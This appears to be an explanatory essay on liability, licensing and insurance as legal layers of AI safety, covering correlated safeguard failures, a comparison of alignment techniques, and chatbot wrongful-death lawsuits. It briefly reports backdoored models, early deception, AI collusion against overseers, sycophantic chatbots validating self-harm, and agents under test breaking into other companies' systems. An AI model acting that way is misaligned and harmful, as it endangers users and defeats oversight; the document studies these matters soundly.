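# Liability, licensing and access restrictions as a non-technical layer of AI safety

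## How laws and institutions can back up technical safeguards

Defense in depth means relying on several safeguards, expecting that they won't all fail at once. The idea began in military strategy, and engineers later applied it to nuclear power, aviation and computer security. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to it when describing their approach to AI safety. Most of the safeguards AI companies combine in this way are technical: training models to refuse dangerous requests, using classifiers to block requests the training misses, and monitoring for misuse.

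Rules, duties and organisations can form a second layer of protection behind technical safeguards. A legislature can restrict who may build or release an AI system, a court can order a developer to pay for harm, and a developer can withhold its strongest model from the public. None of these measures requires anyone to understand what goes on inside a neural network, which is a large part of their appeal while technical methods remain unreliable. But laws take years to pass, the industries they govern try to shape them, and companies can move abroad. A company that shortens its safety testing because a rival is about to overtake it also has the same reason to oppose a law that would require the testing. If both layers fail at the same times, the second adds much less protection than it appears to.

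### The Swiss cheese model

The standard model of defense in depth comes from the study of accidents. In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compared each layer of protection to a slice of Swiss cheese, mostly solid but with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. If a hazard passes through a hole in one slice, the next slice normally stops it. Harm occurs only when holes in many slices briefly line up. Reason counted procedures and administrative controls as slices, alongside alarms, automatic shutdowns and skilled operators, so the model can include a licensing rule as well as a classifier.

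Reason traces the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the hazard, such as the Chernobyl operators who switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions, such as understaffing, time pressure and alarms that nobody trusts, result from earlier decisions by designers, procedure writers and senior managers, and can lie dormant for years. These conditions matter more for joint failure, because one decision about deadlines or staffing can open holes in several slices.

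*Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), uses a surgical example to show how safeguards can fail together. Hospitals use three checks to avoid operating on the wrong side of the body. Technicians label the sides on X-ray films, the surgeon signs the correct spot when first meeting the patient, and staff compare the mark with the records in the operating room. In an emergency, all three can fail. A hurried technician mislabels the film, the surgeon first sees the patient in the operating room, and the patient is unconscious and cannot confirm anything. The emergency is a common cause, a single condition that makes several safeguards fail at once. AHRQ considers such joint failures far more frequent in health care than they would be if safeguards failed independently.

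Another limit of the metaphor is that it draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action, as *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* observes. Someone trying to misuse an AI system looks for holes rather than waiting for them to line up by chance. A company choosing which country's rules to operate under also looks for holes.

### Four instruments

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for American policymakers, sorts interventions by whether they prevent harm or respond to it. Most of the legal and institutional layer consists of four instruments, which differ in who acts, on whom, and when.

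Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, which injured people enforce by suing. A company that expects to lose lawsuits has a reason to prevent harm, so Curl and Rozenshtein class liability as partly preventive. A traditional principle places the duty on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. With AI, it is often hard to tell who that is. Suppose a chatbot gives false medical advice and a user relies on it. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company that built the app could have added warnings, the platform could have labelled the answer, and the user could have checked it.

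A licence is official permission that a company, such as an AI developer or exporter, must obtain before it can lawfully carry out an activity. Licensing lets a public authority act before any harm occurs, so it suits harms that cannot be undone. However, the authority has to foresee those harms, and because AI has so many uses, it risks forbidding many that are harmless. The authority also needs legal powers, technical staff and a budget.

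Under a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, the state requires a supplier to establish, before a sale, who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. Banks have long worked under such rules. A company that rents out AI chips or sells access to a model could likewise admit legitimate users and turn others away. Delegation is the weak point of this approach. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that measures aimed close to the user leave enforcement to companies that may lack the means or the incentive to do it well.

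Under restricted release, a developer offers a model, or some of its capabilities, only to users it has approved. This also acts before harm occurs, and it does not require government involvement. A developer can instead publish the model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone can run without permission. Licences and court orders can then do little about the copies people have already downloaded.

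### Slowness, capture and evasion

Legal rules can come too late to prevent harm. Some harms from AI unfold quickly, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure or a fake video in the last days of an election, and a remedy two years later does nothing to stop them. Rules meant to prevent harm also take time to write. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) described how technology changes fastest, management more slowly, and legislation slowest of all. He cited an estimate that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules. One way to avoid the delay was to give employers a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards and let them choose the method. Such a rule stays useful for longer as technology changes, but the public worried that it was too loose to enforce.

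Capture occurs when a rule or regulator comes to serve the interests of the regulated industry over the public's. Curl and Rozenshtein relay legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that highly concentrated industries gain outsized lobbying power and use it on their regulators. The drafting of recent AI laws provides some evidence for this concern. Concentration also makes oversight easier, since a regulator can watch five companies far more easily than five hundred and the five have more at stake in their reputations, but it leaves those companies better placed to weaken that oversight.

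People can evade a rule by moving the activity, the company or the customer to a jurisdiction it does not cover. Ordinary legal enforcement needs an identifiable defendant whom a court can compel to pay or serve a sentence, so it does not work against foreign adversaries or anonymous users. And where newcomers can enter a market cheaply, a rule that binds only established companies may shift business to less scrupulous ones. Curl and Rozenshtein see a partial answer in hardware, because very few companies design and make advanced AI chips and a government can control that supply even when it cannot reach the end user. They also warn that an unenforceable rule may be worse than none, since it creates an illusion of oversight. This illusion is especially damaging when safeguards are layered, because engineers and officials who believe in a layer that does not exist will require less of the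 others.

Technical safeguards fail in different ways. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its training should have prevented, can succeed in seconds. Alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, may also fail to generalise, so that the model behaves well in situations resembling its training but badly in new ones. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in a language model, a hidden tendency to misbehave when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Combining three standard methods (reinforcement learning from human feedback, fine-tuning on harmless examples, and adversarial training) did not reliably remove it.

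In that last result, three technical methods missed the same flaw, which shows why someone might want a different kind of layer. Defense in depth requires layers that fail for unrelated reasons, and legal and technical safeguards seem to do so, judging by the immediate causes of their failures. For example, a court's backlog doesn't affect whether a jailbreak works, and a classifier blocks just as much after its owner moves to another country.

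### What independence is worth

How much additional safeguards help depends on how correlated their failures are. Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where harm occurs only if all ten fail at once. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that all ten always fail together, the chance is 10%, and nine of the ten safeguards add no protection.

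Real safeguards fall somewhere between, and a modest common cause is enough to spoil the calculation. Take an invented example with two layers, one technical and one legal. Both respond to competitive pressure, meaning the loss a company or state expects if it accepts a cost or delay that its rivals do not. Pressure is high a fifth of the time, and each layer then fails 40% of the time. During the remaining four fifths each fails only 2.5% of the time. Averaged over both conditions, each layer fails 10% of the time:

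0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.10

If the layers were independent, they would fail together 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10). With pressure acting on both, the figure is

0.2 × 0.40² + 0.8 × 0.025² = 0.0325

or 3.25%. Neither layer damages the other in this example. At any given level of pressure they fail independently, and the whole excess comes from their sharing the bad periods, which account for 3.2 of the 3.25 percentage points. An auditor who measured each layer separately would find 10% and 10%, multiply them, and understate the danger by a factor of more than three.

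Adding more layers of this kind helps less than one would hope. Ten of them would fail together about once in 48,000 occasions, compared with once in ten billion if their failures were independent. A less reliable layer can help more if it fails for different reasons. If a safeguard unaffected by competition replaced the legal layer, the joint failure rate would be 10% of the new safeguard's own failure rate. The new pair would be safer than the old one as long as the replacement failed less than 32.5% of the time, a threshold more than three times the legal layer's failure rate. Dung and Mai draw the same lesson for research funding, arguing that a technique that fails differently from the rest often deserves priority over one that fails less often.

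The percentages above are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI. The evidence for common causes of this sort is better in other industries. Rasmussen examined court reports on major accidents, including the Bhopal gas leak, the Flixborough chemical explosion, the Zeebrugge ferry disaster and Chernobyl. He concluded that organisations had drifted toward these accidents over time, under pressure to save money in a competitive environment, and that the accidents were not a coincidence of independent errors. At Zeebrugge, the people responsible for cargo, passengers, scheduling and the ship's design each cut costs in ways that made sense locally, and none of them could see the combined effect.

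Rasmussen explained the drift by pointing out that when a system has several redundant safeguards, breaking one has no visible effect because the others still hold. Staff and managers who skip a safeguard see no bad result, so they skip it again. Each person's margin of safety then depends on whether people in other departments have kept their own safeguards intact. Under steady pressure to cut costs, he argued, the safeguards are likely to decay together, and the redundancy hides the decay.

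He found that the commercial pressure that led operators to cut corners at sea also weakened the institutions overseeing them. His map of conflicts in shipping, drawn from tanker and ferry accidents, shows shipowners influencing the classification societies, which assess whether ships meet technical standards. Owners and societies together failed to keep legislators adequately informed. During the depressed market of the 1980s, competition "neutralised" the insurers and national administrations that might have objected.

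His cases cannot show how often this happens, because accident reports describe companies whose safeguards failed and leave out any that faced equal pressure and kept theirs. Chernobyl is also an odd example, since a Soviet power station had no commercial rivals, though its managers did have targets to meet.

A shared belief, like competition, can weaken several safeguards at once. The International Nuclear Safety Group's *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (2017) applies the logic of layered protection to institutions. It treats the nuclear industry, the regulator and the public as three layers that should be independent and open to challenge from one another. The group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, wrote with the Fukushima Daiichi accident in mind. Japan had an advanced industry, an experienced regulator and visits from international reviewers, including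 a mission in 2007. But organisations throughout the system assumed that Japanese plants were safe and tended not to question this, which weakened all three layers even though they were formally separate.

### Seven alignment techniques compared

No one has carried out a comparable study of how AI's legal and technical layers fail together. The closest is Dung and Mai's study, which covers only technical methods. They examined which of seven failure modes each of seven alignment techniques has. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of not providing safety.

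Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI does much of the rating, using written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will learn the intended behaviour and not the supervisor's mistakes.

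The other four approaches depart further from current practice. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI, a proposal from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can handle, and developers then train a stronger AI on the combined result.

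The first failure mode on the list is an economic one. A safety tax is what safety costs in money, time or performance compared with the less safe option, and a technique fails if developers will not or cannot pay it. The other six concern the systems themselves:

- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour (early deception).
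- AI systems collude against their overseers.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly (emergent misalignment).
- Judging an answer turns out to be little easier than producing it.
- Alignment training generalises in dangerous ways.

Dung and Mai's summary table comes out as follows.

| Technique | Does its safety tax count as a failure mode? | Which of the other six failure modes does it have? |
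|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Five: all except collusion |
| RLAIF | No | All six |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | No | All six |
| AI debate | Unclear | Five: all except early deception |
| Representation engineering | No | Two: early deception, dangerous generalisation |
| Scientist AI | Yes | None for certain; capability jumps and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | One: dangerous generalisation |

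The first three techniques share five failure modes. Dung and Mai say this is because all three adjust a model that has already acquired most of its abilities from a huge body of text, and assume that good answers are easier to recognise than to write. A company that used all three could truthfully claim to have three layers of safeguards, but all of them might fail at once if models began to deceive their trainers early on.

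Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these shared weaknesses, but both have serious handicaps. For the foreseeable future, a Scientist AI would probably be far less capable than a model trained in the usual way, and iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task. Dung and Mai think private developers are unlikely to accept either handicap because they would risk falling behind.

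Together, those two observations suggest that competition does harm both by reducing the number of safeguards and by influencing which ones developers choose. A developer in a race, a situation that economists and AI researchers have modelled formally, will prefer cheap techniques, which are mostly the ones that fail together. It can therefore add more safeguards while barely improving protection.

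Representation engineering is a partial exception, since it is inexpensive and has only two failure modes. But RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share both, so adding it to them would not protect against either. Dung and Mai see more promise in pairing it with debate, which may expose deception. Dangerous generalisation would remain a problem, though, and nobody has yet shown debate working as part of the training of a leading model.

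The comparison is exploratory, as its authors say repeatedly, and its tallies should carry limited weight. A mark in the table means that a technique may fail under some condition, but doesn't estimate how likely that condition is or how often it would make two techniques fail together. The marks are also matters of judgement. The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both. The text also counts capability jumps as a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the table lists them as unclear. The two expensive techniques may look sounder partly because they are untried. Researchers have had years to find flaws in RLHF, while no leading system has been built with iterated amplification.

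The analysis does suggest a role for law. If a licence obliged every developer to accept the same safety tax, none would lose ground to a rival by doing so, and techniques with a higher tax might become practical. Dung and Mai call political action central to making developers willing and able to accept the tax, and think publicly funded projects are better placed than private companies to pursue the methods where it is high. They leave governance measures, monitoring and safety evaluations out of the comparison, but call them promising additions to a layered defence because they work so differently from training methods. However, a licensing rule also imposes a safety tax on a whole national industry. A government may decline to adopt one for fear of losing ground to foreign rivals, just as a company may decline to build a slower, safer model.

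## Liability: lawsuits over chatbot deaths and the limits of damages

Liability avoids part of this problem, because in the United States it applies to AI companies without any new legislation. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, gives everyone a duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a developer owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who are not its customers. Judges made most of these rules case by case, and they can extend them to a new technology while a legislature is still debating it. Parents of teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots brought two of the earliest lawsuits to test how these rules apply to AI.

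### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where users talk to chatbots that play characters, many of them fictional. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*, according to Dawn. In October 2024 she sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court. Lawyers involved in the case call it the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company.

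Garcia argued that the app was a defective product, unsafe in its design and sold without adequate warnings. Character.AI replied that its chatbots' output was speech that users had a First Amendment right to receive. In May 2025 the judge let the design and warning claims go forward and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech.

Lawyers disagree about what this ruling decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court decided that the chatbot was a product, because the claims concerned specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, treats the question as still open. The judge ruled only on whether the case could continue, and other courts don't have to follow her, so settling the point would have taken a trial and an appeal.

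Neither took place. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that all the defendants had agreed to settle with Garcia, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026. They also settled four other cases and did not disclose the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) notes that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case. The settlement spared the family a trial, but no court decided whether the design was defective or whether it had contributed to Sewell's death. Van der Merwe and colleagues see this as a general weakness of tort law, because most viable claims settle and judges get few chances to work out how old rules apply to new products.

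Character.AI changed its app well before the settlement. When Garcia sued, the company announced new safety measures, including a pop-up directing users at risk to a suicide-prevention line. In October 2025 it announced a much larger change, a ban on open-ended chat for under-18s. The ban took effect that November, 21 months after Sewell's death.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, Asianet Newsable reported. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* recounts that they alleged ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life, and that they made public chat logs in which it validated what they called his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI denies responsibility.

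Lawyers for other families filed seven more suits against OpenAI that November, and soon petitioned to have all eight cases heard together. OpenAI supported the petition and the Raines opposed it. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, granted it. By then there were 12 cases, and the order paused all of them until a coordinating judge took over. In the meantime, it barred further argument over whether the complaints were legally sound.

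Combining the cases made sense because the petitioning lawyers expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and coordination would avoid repeating that work 12 times. But the Raines had sued more than two months before the other petitioning families, and coordination tied their case to the pace of the rest. By December 2026 there were no reports of a trial date or of any ruling on the merits.

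*More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reports that survivors of a school shooting in Canada filed 30 suits in one day. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October 2026.

The eight cases in the original petition all concern GPT-4o, a model that the plaintiffs call sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when their beliefs were dangerous. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, but brought it back for paying customers within days because users complained. In September, a month after the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.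 Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, had died the day before. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for stopping her medication.

### What the families have to prove

In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused harm for which a court can award damages.

Duty is the easiest of these to prove for a family whose child used the product, but companies still contest which duties apply. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service". If judges accept that description, the Raines could lose their product-liability claims, which in many states are easier to prove than negligence. The companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. Plaintiffs try to avoid it by basing their claims on design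 choices, such as ChatGPT's memory for personal details and its human-like displays of empathy, instead of on particular messages.

To prove breach, a plaintiff has to show that the company took less than reasonable care. Wan's parents rely on OpenAI's published rules for its models. Those rules forbid reproducing copyrighted text whatever the user wants, but give less weight to the guidance against regulated medical advice. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a firm limit and chose not to build one for prescriptions. The argument is clever, but it may also lead companies to publish less about how their models should behave.

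A company can be liable for carelessness even if its rivals were equally careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one at the time, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. Similarly, if AI developers all cut their testing to keep up with one another, a court can still hold that the whole industry tests too little.

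Causation is harder to establish. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI blames the death, to the extent that anything caused it, on Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. In the school-shooting cases, a third person directly harmed the victims. Courts have tended to excuse a defendant when someone else's misuse was unforeseeable, but AI companies regularly warn the public about misuse of their own products, which makes that defence awkward. Even so, van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ on this, as they have in lawsuits against gun manufacturers.

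AI agents complicate causation further because they carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, and the step that caused the harm may be one that neither the user nor the developer foresaw. Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI* that a California law, AB 316, prevents companies from using an AI system's autonomy as a complete defence. The law leaves open how to divide the blame. Yao proposes that courts read the log of the interaction to find where the system departed from what the user had authorised. His example, based on Garcia's case, is a companion chatbot that drifts toward encouraging self-harm without any instruction to do so.

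Chatbot deaths are unusually well suited to tort law because there is one victim, one product and often a written record of their exchanges. But if a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. Harms such as election interference may leave no individual with an injury that a court would recognise.

The last part, damages, compensates the plaintiff for what she lost. It doesn't normally make the company pay for the danger it created for everyone else, so a developer that takes a large risk and happens to harm no one pays nothing.

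### Nearly two years from death to settlement

The two cases give a rough measure of how long liability takes.

| Step | Garcia | Raine |
|---|---|---|
| Death | February 2024 | April 2025 |
| Lawsuit | October 2024, after 8 months | August 2025, after 4 months |
| Ruling that claims may proceed | May 2025, after 15 months | None known by December 2026 |
| Settlement or verdict | January 2026, after nearly 2 years | None known after 20 months |
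| Largest product change | November 2025, after 21 months | February 2026, after 10 months |

Garcia's case was quick by the standards of civil litigation. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that a tort claim usually takes several years, and sometimes decades, to go from filing to final judgment. But even the 23 months between Sewell's death and the settlement were longer than the 21 months that GPT-4o was on the market after OpenAI launched it in May 2024.

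The companies made their main changes before any court ordered them to, which suggests that a lawsuit can change a company's behavior through the threat of cost and bad publicity long before a verdict. But it is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed. Both companies also faced attention from journalists, regulators and Congress, and OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because very few people still used it.

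When a product injures people one at a time, even a late response by the company protects later users. Liability can help against a single catastrophe only if the prospect of paying damages makes a company more careful beforehand.

### Shavell's comparison and the judgment-proof problem

The economist Steven Shavell set out when that prospect is enough in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compared the two approaches on four points:

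- Who knows more about the risk and the cost of reducing it? If companies do, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
- Could the company pay for all the harm it might cause? If it couldn't, liability gives it too little reason to be careful.
- Would victims actually sue? Companies can ignore harms that are widely spread, slow to appear or hard to trace.
- What does the system cost to run? Regulators have to supervise everyone, while courts deal only with cases where something has gone wrong.

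The first and fourth points usually favour liability, and the second and third favour regulation where they apply. Shavell concluded that a sensible society would often use both.

AI developers know far more about their models than any public agency does, which supports liability. Catastrophic risks are a strong argument against relying on it because of what economists call the judgment-proof problem. A company is judgment-proof to the extent that a court could award more than the company can pay.

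Take an invented example. An AI developer has $100 billion in assets and runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. For $200 million it could halve that risk. The precaution would reduce society's expected loss by

(1/1,000 − 1/2,000) × $1 trillion = $500 million

which is well worth $200 million. But the most the developer can lose is $100 billion. Even if the law made it pay for any harm it caused, the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only

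(1/1,000 − 1/2,000) × $100 billion = $50 million

so it would come out $150 million ahead by declining. Its assets would have to reach $400 billion before the precaution paid for itself. A few technology companies have a higher stock-market value than that, but much of the value depends on investors' hopes for future profits, which might vanish on the day of the catastrophe.

Suppose the precaution also delays the developer's next model, and rivals take $400 million of its profits. Society loses little from this, since most customers buy a similar model elsewhere. But the developer's private cost rises to $600 million, which exceeds the whole $500 million benefit, so it would now refuse the precaution even if it could pay the full trillion dollars. Competition is a separate problem from limited assets, and it would remain after the asset problem was fixed unless the rivals took the same precaution.

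Plaintiffs in the chatbot lawsuits are already looking for defendants who can pay. Garcia sued Google as well as Character.AI, a much smaller company. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, notes that Character.AI's founders had worked at Google on the technology behind chatbots, and that Google later rehired them. The Raines have sued unidentified OpenAI investors. Adding defendants can easily cover the damages for one death, but almost none of them could pay for a trillion-dollar loss.

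Judges and legislators may limit payments further. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts sometimes find reasons to restrict liability when the total would be enormous. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped American nuclear operators' liability at the amount of insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues point out that this helps victims to be paid quickly but does not limit the size of an accident.

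### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took all reasonable care. Victims don't have to prove a breach of duty, which would help when the evidence is in a developer's systems. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to look for precautions that no court or regulator has thought of yet.

American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Training and releasing frontier models might qualify, since very few firms do it and the risks could be unusually large. But van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts rarely add new activities to this category, and usually stop applying this form of strict liability to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it.

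Strict liability doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, and can make it slightly worse. Suppose the developer in the example above is liable only for negligence, and courts regard the $200 million precaution as reasonable care. Taking the precaution would then save the developer its full expected liability of $100 million (1/1,000 × $100 billion), twice what it would save under strict liability. Both savings are less than the precaution costs, so the developer would still skip it, and the larger saving depends on a court being able to tell that the precaution was missing.

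### Punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by legal scholar Gabriel Weil, argues that courts should award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The award would reflect the catastrophe the company had risked, and the company would pay it before a catastrophe left it with damages it could never cover.

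The invented example shows how this could work. The developer's behaviour creates an expected loss of $1 billion (1/1,000 × $1 trillion), but its own expected bill is only $100 million. The remaining $900 million is a risk it imposes on others for free. Suppose there is also a 1-in-50 chance of a near miss, an accident with the same causes that does $10 million of damage. To charge the developer for the missing $900 million, a court would have to award

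$900 million ÷ 1/50 = $45 billion

in punitive damages for each near miss. If the precaution halved the chance of near misses too, it would now save the developer $450 million in expected punitive damages, on top of the original $50 million. Together these equal the full $500 million benefit to society, and the developer would gladly spend the $200 million.

In theory this repairs the incentive completely, but a judge would have to approve a $45 billion penalty for a $10 million accident. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and this award would be 4,500 times. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so the proposal would require a considerable change in the law.

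The calculation also requires estimating the probability of something that has never happened. If a jury thought the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right award would be a tenth as large. Experts' estimates for AI differ by at least that much. Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without reducing the larger danger. They would have a strong reason to hide near misses, such as the 2026 incidents in which AI agents under test broke into other companies' systems.

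But even a much smaller multiple would help. Weil's proposal is the only one of these fixes that makes a company pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, and it works even when the company could not afford the damages from one.

### Compulsory insurance

A government could also require developers to buy insurance. An insurer adds its own money to what victims can recover, and it has a reason to inspect its clients and charge the careless ones more. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident, so it may take less care, a problem economists call moral hazard.

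*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard they create. Insurers reduce harm overall only if they do. Insurers can make clients pay part of each claim, set premiums according to risk, require safety practices, fund safety research, and lobby for stricter regulation of the industry they insure. But they have sometimes underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information.

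Trout expects insurance to help least when a product harms its own buyers, because they can take their business elsewhere. He expects it to help most with rare, catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because managers tend to underestimate these risks and customers have little reason to punish a company before an accident happens. In AI, he also finds overconfident founders and a race for market share that developers may see as a matter of survival, both of which give insurers more to correct.

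Trout would prefer to require only a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, through a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned. With no competitors, the insurer would not need to relax its standards to keep clients. A mutual would also give each developer a direct interest in its rivals' safety, since all of them would share the cost of an accident. But the companies it was supposed to discipline would own it, so capture is an obvious concern. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research.

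The developer would also need far more cover than any insurer would offer a single client. In the invented example, the precaution pays for itself only with at least $300 billion of cover on top of the developer's $100 billion in assets, and only if the insurer can observe the precaution and reduce the premium accordingly. A smaller policy could still pay for inspections, which may be worth more than the cover.

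Ordinary insurers have been moving away from AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies excluding AI-related claims. Exclusions avoid moral hazard because the company keeps the whole risk, but they also mean that no insurer checks how the company manages it. Trout predicts roughly this outcome, which is why he thinks the useful kind of insurance won't appear unless governments require it.

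### Two European directives

The European Union instead tried to write liability rules for AI in advance. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT launched, the European Commission proposed two directives.

The AI Liability Directive would have helped people suing over someone's fault, such as a developer's failure to follow safety rules. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases they could also have presumed that the fault led to the AI's harmful output, leaving the company to prove otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. The announcement came in a work programme largely about reducing regulatory burdens and making European business more competitive.

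The second proposal became the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, more than four years after the Commission proposed it. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, a question that Garcia's case left unresolved in America. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order disclosure of evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The harms covered include medically recognised damage to mental health.

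If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also lets a victim sue its importer or its authorised representative in Europe. A developer can therefore avoid the rule by leaving the European market, but not just by moving its headquarters. However, a representative may have few assets, and the directive doesn't help a company pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. Software on the market before the deadline stays under the old rules, which date from 1985.

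The EU therefore kept the more general reform, which covers ordinary household products as well as chatbots, and dropped the one specific to AI. The decision shows that a liability rule has to get through a legislature that worries about competitiveness before any court can apply it. It can't prove that competitive pressure was why the EU dropped the AI directive, because member states had other objections and some thought the two directives overlapped.

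### Do courts fail for different reasons?

Judges have little stake in the AI race, since they don't lose business if a trial delays a product or a foreign developer takes the lead. When liability fails, the causes are usually crowded courts, missing evidence, settlements and defendants who can't pay, and most of these would exist without any competition between AI companies. Liability may therefore fail at different times from other safeguards, in which case it can add a lot of protection even if it is unreliable.

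Competition can even strengthen a plaintiff's case. The families suing OpenAI allege that it rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing. If they can prove this, they can use the haste that weakened the technical safeguards as evidence of negligence.

Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that courts are also harder to capture than a single regulator, because a company would have to influence many of them across many states. One family's case illustrates the point. After a man killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under the influence of delusions that ChatGPT had reinforced, the two estates sued OpenAI separately in state and federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss the federal suit because of the state one. He refused in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, so a second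 court will consider much of the same evidence.

The lawsuits are less independent of one another than their number suggests, though. The eight state attorneys general use the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the states' complaints, so a weak argument in one is probably in all of them. The 12 California cases are also coordinated before a single judge, whose view of whether ChatGPT is a product could decide a central issue for every family.

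Competition can also affect liability by shaping the law that courts apply. Legislatures can cap damages, drop a proposed rule as the EU did, or offer developers protection from lawsuits in exchange for private audits. Industry groups have long lobbied American states to restrict tort claims. Competition can also affect the evidence, because courts treat a failure to follow common safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If competition keeps those standards low, plaintiffs lose some of their best evidence and have to persuade a court that the whole industry's standards are inadequate, as the judges found in the tugboat case.

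Competition between AI companies weakens liability most seriously through its effect on their own decisions, even though the courts may be entirely independent of it. Liability prevents a catastrophe only if managers take a possible future judgment seriously today. A company that expects to fail unless it releases its next model soon has little reason to fear a lawsuit that might bankrupt it in five years. Courts can still act after harms like those in the Garcia and Raine cases, and later users benefit. But when a harm is too large to compensate, liability can help only by deterring it, and deterrence is weakest when competition is strongest.

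## Licensing: the order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

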